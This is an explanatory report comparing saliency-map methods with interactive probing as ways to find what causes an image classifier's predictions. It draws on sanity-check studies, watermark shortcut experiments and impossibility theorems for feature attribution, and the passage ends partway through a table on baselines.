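# Saliency maps and interactive probing: which one identifies the true cause of an image classifier's prediction?

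## What are saliency maps, interactive probes and causes of a prediction?

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the parts that mattered to an image classifier's prediction. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, computed such maps for a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling, and the maps marked little besides the region around the mouth. But when they edited the photographs to add makeup or alter skin tone, the classifier's score changed on several faces even though the mouth hardly did. This second procedure is interactive probing, in which a person or a program changes the image or something inside the model, observes the output, and uses it to choose the next change. It is unsettled which method more often leads its user to the true cause of a prediction, partly because "saliency map" covers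 half a dozen calculations and "cause" has more than one meaning.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers and returns a score for each possible label. The network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, is typical of the models on which researchers developed most map methods. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, about 150,000 numbers in all. Each of the early layers slides small learned filters over the output of the layer before it, sets negative responses to zero (an operation known as ReLU) and often keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map. The last layers combine these responses into 1,000 class scores $S_c$, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities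 that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Training adjusts the filters until the probabilities fit the labels of about 1.3 million photographs. The filters can come to rely on any regularity that improves this fit, whether or not a person would use it.

A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore used raw scores rather than probabilities to generate images typical of a class. They also computed their saliency maps from raw scores.

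### How the main kinds of map work

Every saliency map is a feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Saliency methods differ in how they define "contribution".

The simplest answer is the gradient. In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the score:

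$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues obtained all of these weights in one backward pass through the network, then gave each pixel the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. A pixel is bright on the map if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. The last step discards the direction of the effect and the channel it came from, so the map contains no information about colour, even when the score depends on colour.

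Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced at least some of the speckle to derivatives that swing sharply between images no person could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to $n$ copies of the image, compute a map $M_c$ for each copy and take the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

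"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the most pleasing maps, and that using more than about 50 noisy copies of the image made little further difference. The maps were judged by eye because there was no ground truth to measure against, and the paper allows that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does. So although a SmoothGrad map is easier to read than a plain one, it isn't necessarily more correct.

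Gradients have another weakness, which averaging over nearby images does little to cure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give $x$ no importance, although $x$ is the only thing the output depends on. Integrated Gradients, their own method, starts from a baseline image $x'$ (usually all black), moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

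$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

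However, the attributions depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and so gets no attribution, however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues make a similar point about maps that multiply gradients by pixel values: such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background. The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, although setting either variable to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns half to each. They call preferring one result to the other somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms single out the straight-line method, but *Local Additive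 Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Grad-CAM does not go all the way back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, where feature maps still keep their position in the image but tend to respond to whole parts of objects. They average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight for that map, add the maps up with those weights, and set negative values to zero:

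$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the networks used, the result is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the photograph. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the grid shows well enough where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a fixed quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the whole output at the top of the network and pass it down one layer at a time. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each input neuron $i$ a share in proportion to what $i$ supplied, its activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$:

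$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If a neuron with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and −1, its two inputs get 1.5 and −0.5. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the prediction, with positive values for evidence supporting the label and negative values for evidence against it. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that this conservation alone does not guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can assign different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

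Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and when the face was hidden and the ball was visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The method is slow because the network has to run again for every position. Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM partly as a substitute that produces very similar maps on their cat-and-dog picture with a small fraction of the computation.

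Many newer classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into patches and weigh them against one another using a mechanism called attention. The overview *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists saliency methods built for transformers. One combines the attention weights across layers, and another adapts relevance propagation. Both again produce a heat map over the image.

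*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which later experiments often compare with saliency maps. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from random pictures. The TCAV score is the share of images of a class, such as zebras, whose score for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction.

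### What makes something a cause of a prediction

A property of an image is a cause of a prediction if changing that property, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. *Causation and manipulability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes theories of this kind as treating causes as handles for manipulating their effects. The definition concerns the model rather than the world, so a tumour does not cause the output "tumour" if the model would have given the same answer without it.

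Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put the definition into a formula for a concept $C$ that is either present or absent:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big(f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big) - \mathbb{E}_g\big(f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big)$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for an image $I$, $g$ is the process that produces the images, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over them. The operator $do(C=1)$ means putting the concept into the image, which can give a different answer from selecting images that already contain it. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, but the classifier ignores cars when it scores "bicycle". Images with cars will have higher bicycle scores on average, but editing out the cars won't change those scores.

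Goyal and colleagues built a small version of this case. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90 per cent of the horizontal bars red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars green. Given enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Flipping a bar's colour did not change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV still gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0, probably because colour and class were so closely correlated in the data.

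The hard part of the definition is "with the rest held fixed". This condition is easy to meet when recolouring a drawn bar. But measuring what a doctor's sex contributes to the label "doctor" would require replacing each man in the photographs with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Some pairs of concepts also exclude each other, so it is impossible to change one without changing the other.

Intervening on single pixels is simpler, since one can just mask them. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) treat each pixel as either visible (1) or masked (0) and distinguish two meanings of "these pixels caused the label". A set of pixels is sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if the label changes when only that set is masked. In both cases they look for the smallest such set.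 A ResNet50, a widely used network, labelled a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. A tiny set of pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with confidence 0.04. In a photograph of a ladybug, a few pixels were enough for the label "ladybug", adding a handful more changed it to "eft" (a young newt), and the full image was again labelled "ladybug". A prediction can thus have several causes, and revealing more of the image can change the label that a smaller part produced.

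The same framework also allows changing pixels to new values. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) starts from a brain scan in which a classifier has missed a tumour and looks for roughly the smallest change, to the fewest pixels, that would make the classifier output "tumour".

### Location, property and legitimacy

People who ask why a classifier gave a label may want to know where in the image the evidence lies, which property of that region matters, or whether that property is a legitimate sign of the label. They can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the other two.

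Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show that a saliency map can mark the parts of an image that mattered without showing which of their properties mattered. Their map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the colour of these parts mattered, their shape, or both. In another example, a model estimates people's ages, and the maps for three faces all mark the eyes. According to their analysis, the model was responding to large irises in the child, the visible white of the eye in the young adult and wrinkles in the oldest person.

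Even the location a saliency map should highlight depends on the comparison the user has in mind. Elisha and colleagues observe that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the image is classified as a dog rather than a cat. They also note that the field hasn't agreed on which kind of comparison a saliency map is meant to explain.

No measurement on the model can settle whether a cue is a legitimate basis for a prediction. In a 2021 case reproduced in the course notes *Saliency Maps*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that a classifier of chest radiographs had picked up on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The tag was a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A saliency map can show where the tag is, and erasing the tag can confirm that it affects the output, but recognizing that it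 shouldn't takes some knowledge of medicine.

### Static explanations and interactive probes

Users can look at a static explanation but can't question or change it. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, sort the complaints about static explanations of vision models into three groups: they show too much at once, they leave users to work out what object or attribute the marked pixels belong to, and they give no way to explore further. One of the interactive tools they tested lets the user alter a part of the bird in the picture and see whether the prediction changes, which is what this report means by interactive probing. Two others, a slider that hides the less important regions and a label that appears under the cursor, don't count as probes because they change only the display. Kirchler and colleagues describe probing as a loop: form a hypothesis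 about what the classifier is sensitive to, edit the image to express it, and see whether the output supports it.

Suppose a classifier separates white daisies from orange poppies using only the average colour of the petals. For a photograph of a poppy, it returns 0.95 for "poppy". The saliency map correctly marks the petals, since no change elsewhere would affect the score. But a user who recognises poppies by their cupped shape may well conclude from the map that the classifier uses shape too. The map for a classifier that did use shape would also mark the petals, perhaps more brightly along their edges, and on a grid of 14 by 14 cells the difference could easily vanish. The user then recolours the petals white without changing their outline. The score falls to 0.05, whereas a shape classifier's score would have stayed near 0.95. As a check, the user recolours the leaves and the score does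 not change, which shows that not every edit lowers it.

Kirchler and colleagues probed a real classifier for oxeye daisies and Californian poppies and found that colour was the main difference between the classes, but not the only one. The classifier still labelled a flower with a daisy's white petals and yellow centre but a poppy's form as a poppy, with moderate confidence. A user who stopped after one recolouring would have missed the effect of form.

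Occlusion has features of both saliency maps and interactive probes. Each placement of the grey square is an intervention on the image, and its effect on the output is measured, so an occlusion map records a long series of automated probes. It differs from recolouring the petals in two ways. The program works through a fixed list of positions regardless of earlier results, whereas a person probing the classifier chooses each edit based on the result of the last. The program also makes only one kind of edit. A grey square over the petals removes their colour, outline and texture together, so the fall in the score cannot be attributed to any one of them.

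## Do saliency maps show what the model has learned?

The best-known success of saliency maps involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image as statistics. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. But in a picture of a horse and rider, the network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body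 language.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, which the map had only suggested.

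The case counts in favour of maps, because the two models produced different maps for the same picture and the results of the edits matched both. It has also encouraged the broader belief that a bright spot on a map shows something the model learned in training. That follows only if a model that hadn't learned it would produce a map without the spot.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps of some photographs with the output of an edge detector on the same photographs. An edge detector is a simple image filter that involves no model or training, yet its output looked very much like some of the maps. If a map carries information about a model, it should change when the model changes, and Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of whether it does.

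The first test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. In one version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layer nearest the output, then each earlier layer in turn, recomputing the maps at each step until no trained weights were left. In another, they randomised a single layer at a time and kept the rest as trained. They used Inception v3, a network that classifies everyday photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

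The second test uses a network trained on images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. Training continues until the network reproduces more than 95 per cent of these labels. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing how images relate to labels.

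Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation did worse. It computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which gives crisp outlines. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are Guided Backpropagation maps multiplied by Grad-CAM maps, also barely changed. After training on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation maps looked somewhat different but still marked most of the digit.

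The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the signs of the attributions are kept. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But with the signs kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Many displays show only the strength of each pixel's attribution, so a viewer could mistake the map of a randomised network for that of a working one.

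They offer two reasons why the image shows through. Some methods, including Integrated Gradients, roughly multiply the gradient by the pixel values, and if the gradient is random, the product still looks like the picture. The other reason applies to gradients themselves. Consider a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image $x$, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get an output $\ell$. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel $p$ is

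$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\,a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine cells of the filter, counted from its centre, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, $a$ has the same value at all nine positions, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some of the values switch and the gradient changes. The outline therefore appears on the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

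### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images affected the results. A typical test picture has one object in the middle and little else. A random network may well respond most to that object, and a correct map for a trained network would mark it too. If so, similar maps from the two networks would not be evidence against the method that produced them.

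They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should respond to something more specific. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. It marked the digit or the shape, depending on the task, and marked the espresso but not the baboon. Plain gradients did equally well.

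Yona and Greenfeld used artificial tasks and judged example maps by eye. Their results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They don't help someone with an ordinary photograph of a single object, because its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, known as SSIM, contains the factor

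$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method returned pure noise, the covariance would be about zero and the two maps would count as very different. A worthless method would thus get close to the best possible score. Since the gradients of deep networks behave much like noise, plain gradient maps may owe some of their good results to this.

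Binder and colleagues also point out that a partly randomised network still contains trained layers. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a correct map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, even the output may change little. Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. The map should then stay much the same, and a method whose map changed completely would be wrong.

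Finally, Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with a form of occlusion. They blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how fast the prediction weakened. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do poorly on the randomisation test, but they clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this one. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring also has problems, since it produces images unlike any in training. Several of them had developed LRP and so had a stake in the result, but their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it.

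Neither paper disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation affects the map at all, and stop using it to rank methods that pass. Later work has mostly followed this approach. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version of the test that reduces the influence of noise and another that doesn't use the biased similarity measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still applies the weight test to new variants of LRP, but only as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Passing them also doesn't protect a map from tampering, since an attacker can alter it without changing the prediction.

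### Comparing a model that uses a watermark with models that don't

Randomisation tests compare a trained model with a randomised one. But someone looking for shortcuts needs to distinguish a working model that relies on a cue from a working model that doesn't. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) set up this second comparison using a watermark much like the one in the horse pictures.

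The researchers made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent white watermark (a logo with some text) covered part of the picture in 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, half the photographs of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help predict the label. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

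Comparing the networks' AUROC on three test sets shows whether they had learned the shortcut. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks trained on confounded data scored 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, and 0.86 when there was no watermark. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that they were using the watermark. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on all three test sets.

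Clark and colleagues then made a copy of every test image with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both. Their measure, relative importance on the watermark (RIW), divides the average importance of a pixel in the watermark by the average over the whole image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} a_w}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the three colour channels. $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of $D_w = 1{,}983$ watermark pixels, and $D = 16{,}384$ is the number of pixels in the image. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels get twice the average importance.

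They tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. Gradient SHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients, samples random points on the path from the baseline. Deconvolution resembles Guided Backpropagation. For comparison, they also ran an edge filter, which does not use the model. The average values for cat images with the watermark were as follows.

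| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On the same images without the watermark, all the methods gave the region where it would have been values of about 1.0 to 1.2. So the maps highlighted the watermark whenever it was present, even for models trained without one. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether training had been confounded or balanced explained at most 3 per cent. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied between images.

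Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect visual prominence, meaning how strongly a structure stands out through brightness or sharp edges. They suspect that this also explains other apparent successes. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a map could mark them without reflecting anything the model has learned.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. Clark and colleagues trained networks to separate 15,000 images of animals from 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The networks learned this shortcut too, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on test data where lightness was unrelated to the class. Dark and bright were equally useful clues in training, so a map of what the network had learned should treat them alike. But four of the five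 methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Only Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures, and it did so only for networks that relied on lightness.

### How far the watermark result reaches

The 3 per cent figure understates how sensitive the maps were to training. Clark and colleagues calculated it over images with and without the watermark together, and the difference between those two groups is much larger than any other effect. Among watermarked cats alone, LRP-ε averaged 1.97 for the confounded networks and 1.76 for the balanced ones. That gap of 0.21 is far from negligible, since the reported standard errors imply that values for individual images typically lie about 0.24 from their average.

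This doesn't make the usual way of reading a map reliable, though, because a user normally has one model and nothing to compare it with. Networks trained without watermarked images scored 2.32, so anyone who flagged models by how brightly the watermark shows would flag those networks first. A value of 1.97 is therefore not clear evidence of a shortcut.

The saliency maps for the networks trained without watermarks may not have been wrong. A watermark can affect a model's output even if the model never saw one in training, and here it apparently did. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the cats and half the dogs had the watermark, and to 0.85 when it was mostly on dogs. This pattern suggests that the watermark lowered the "dog" score. If so, it was a cause of those predictions, and a map that highlighted it was right about the model, even though the model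 had learned no shortcut.

The balanced networks are a better test, since the watermark hardly affected their accuracy. But they too may have used its pixels, for instance to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues count importance as misleading if the highlighted feature carries no information about the label, but changing such a feature could still change the output. They had every test image with and without the watermark, so they could have measured how much the watermark changed each network's score. Instead, they report accuracy over whole test sets, which doesn't show how much of the importance given to the watermark was a mistake.

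Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the models. In the confounded networks, the watermark should count consistently towards "dog", whereas in the balanced ones, positive and negative values might largely cancel out. Adebayo and colleagues had found that changing the model changes the signs of Integrated Gradients values but barely changes their absolute values. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) averaged signed LRP values over a watermark and found that it ranked higher among the parts of the image when a larger share of the training images had carried it.

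One result from Clark and colleagues holds up against most of these objections. They repeated the watermark experiment using inverted colour codes, with 1 for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks learned the shortcut just as well. Yet for the confounded networks, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked region less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. These maps would have led users away from a cue the model relied on, only because white was now encoded as a low number.

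The inversion also complicates the conclusion about visual prominence. The watermark was as conspicuous to a person as before, so for these three methods the size of the pixel values seems to matter more than how much a structure stands out. For Integrated Gradients, this follows from the choice of baseline, because inverting the code turns a baseline of zero from black to white. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark after the inversion, as the edge filter did, so prominence remains a good explanation for them.

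No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared by December 2026. The paper's main gap is that it covers only one small type of network and leaves out plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the two methods that did best in the randomisation tests. The horse case doesn't fit the paper neatly either. The deep network's map marked the horse and rider even though the tag was in the picture, and the model that relied on the tag wasn't a neural network.

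A classroom experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests gradient maps and Grad-CAM on a very small scale. The training set had 300 photographs of cats and 300 of cars, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every car picture. The network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly when the cars had the square and 63 per cent when they didn't. On images with the square, its gradient map peaked inside the square 96 per cent of the time and its Grad-CAM map 100 per cent. For a network trained without the square, neither map ever peaked there.

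We would want a saliency map to give this result, but the shortcut was about as easy to detect as a shortcut can be. The square was on every car and no cat, whereas the watermark used by Clark and colleagues was on a fifth of the cats and missing from a fifth of the dogs. The experiment also had no balanced network for comparison. On photographs without the square, the shortcut network's Grad-CAM map still peaked in the same corner 92 per cent of the time. That is arguably correct, since adding a square there would change the output. But a user who had only those photographs would see a bright patch over ordinary background, with no hint that a white square mattered.

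## Can an attribution say what would happen if the image were different?

A saliency map may correctly mark a region that affects the prediction. Someone who wants to act on the map, for instance to repair a faulty classifier, usually also wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if that region were darker, rounder or a different colour. Several mathematical results limit how far an attribution can answer that question.

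### A place is not a property

*Signal or noise?* examines classifiers of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A heat map of a recording may highlight the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat. The network might be responding to the bump's height, its shape, or the QT interval, a duration that ends where the T-wave does. A cardiologist would treat these as different findings, but the heat map can look the same for all three.

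Photographs have the same problem, as the map of the woodpecker's head showed. When a map leaves the reason for a prediction unclear, people tend to assume it was a part of the object. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw maps talked more about features such as legs and outlines, relative to general attributes such as colour, than participants who didn't. In the classifier of daisies and poppies, however, colour mattered most.

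The attribution of a region also leaves open which way a change would push the score. Let $x$ be the strength of some feature, on a scale where 0 means absent and 1 is its strength in the photograph, and take two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both outputs go from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 must give the feature an attribution of 1 in each model. If $x$ then increases to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1, but the output of $g$ falls to 0.88 because $g$ peaks at $x = 0.75$. A user who takes the attribution of 1 to mean that increasing the feature would raise the score is right about $f$ but wrong about $g$.

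A plain gradient does distinguish the two models, since the slope at $x = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. But many gradient maps show only absolute values, which makes the models look identical again.

### The impossibility theorems

The example is an instance of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large family of methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Write $\phi_j(f,x)$ for the attribution of feature $j$ when model $f$ receives input $x$. Completeness is the property already met in Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline may now be a whole distribution $\mu$ of inputs instead of a single one:

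$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mu}\, f(x')$$

Linearity means that a weighted sum of two models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions:

$$\phi(af + bg,\, x) = a\,\phi(f,x) + b\,\phi(g,x)$$

Integrated Gradients is complete and linear. So is SHAP, a relative of the Shapley–Shubik method that fills in missing features from the baseline distribution. Plain gradients are linear but not complete, and Grad-CAM is neither, so the theorems don't cover them.

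The theorems treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a small increase in feature $j$ raises the output and that it lowers it. The user sees the attributions and applies some rule to choose between the hypotheses, possibly with a coin toss. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right among all the models for which the first hypothesis holds, and its specificity is the same for the second. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. For a complete and linear method, no rule can beat that total:

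$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

This result requires a moderately rich class of models, one flexible enough to change near the input without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The question must also concern behaviour close to the input, while the baseline extends further from it. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to local behaviour, the search for spurious features, and algorithmic recourse (finding a change to the input that would alter the decision).

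The proof constructs two models that have the same attributions and opposite behaviour. Start with a model $f$ whose output rises with feature $j$. Add a correction $c$ that depends only on this feature, is zero at the actual input, averages zero over the baseline, and slopes steeply downwards at the actual input. The output of $f + c$ falls when the feature increases. By completeness, the attributions of $c$ sum to zero. Integrated Gradients and SHAP assign zero to features that a function ignores, so the attribution of $c$ to feature $j$ must also be zero. By linearity, $f + c$ has the same attributions as $f$. Any rule that infers behaviour from attributions alone will give the same answer for both models, so its chance of being right about one equals its chance of being wrong about the other. In the example above, the correction is $g - f = 2x(1 - x)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and has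 a slope of −2 at 1.

Sensitivity and specificity here are worst-case values over all the models in the class, and the methods might do better on a network trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing there too, and the results for Integrated Gradients depended on the baseline.

They advise defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For $f$ and $g$, one extra evaluation at $x = 1.1$ is enough. A question about a whole range of changes needs more evaluations. Suppose the user draws changes at random from that range, and at least 5 per cent of the possible changes would break the pattern the user expects. The chance that 60 draws miss every exception is at most $0.95^{60}$, or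 just under 5 per cent. This method is much the same as probing, and it works only if the user can say which changes matter and can make them.

### Choosing a baseline is choosing a question

An attribution does describe the effect of one particular change, namely the move from the baseline to the actual input. With a single feature, Integrated Gradients is just the difference between the two outputs. Its value at $x = 1$ for the models above varies with the baseline:

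| Baseline | Attribution in $f$ | Attribution in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.08 |

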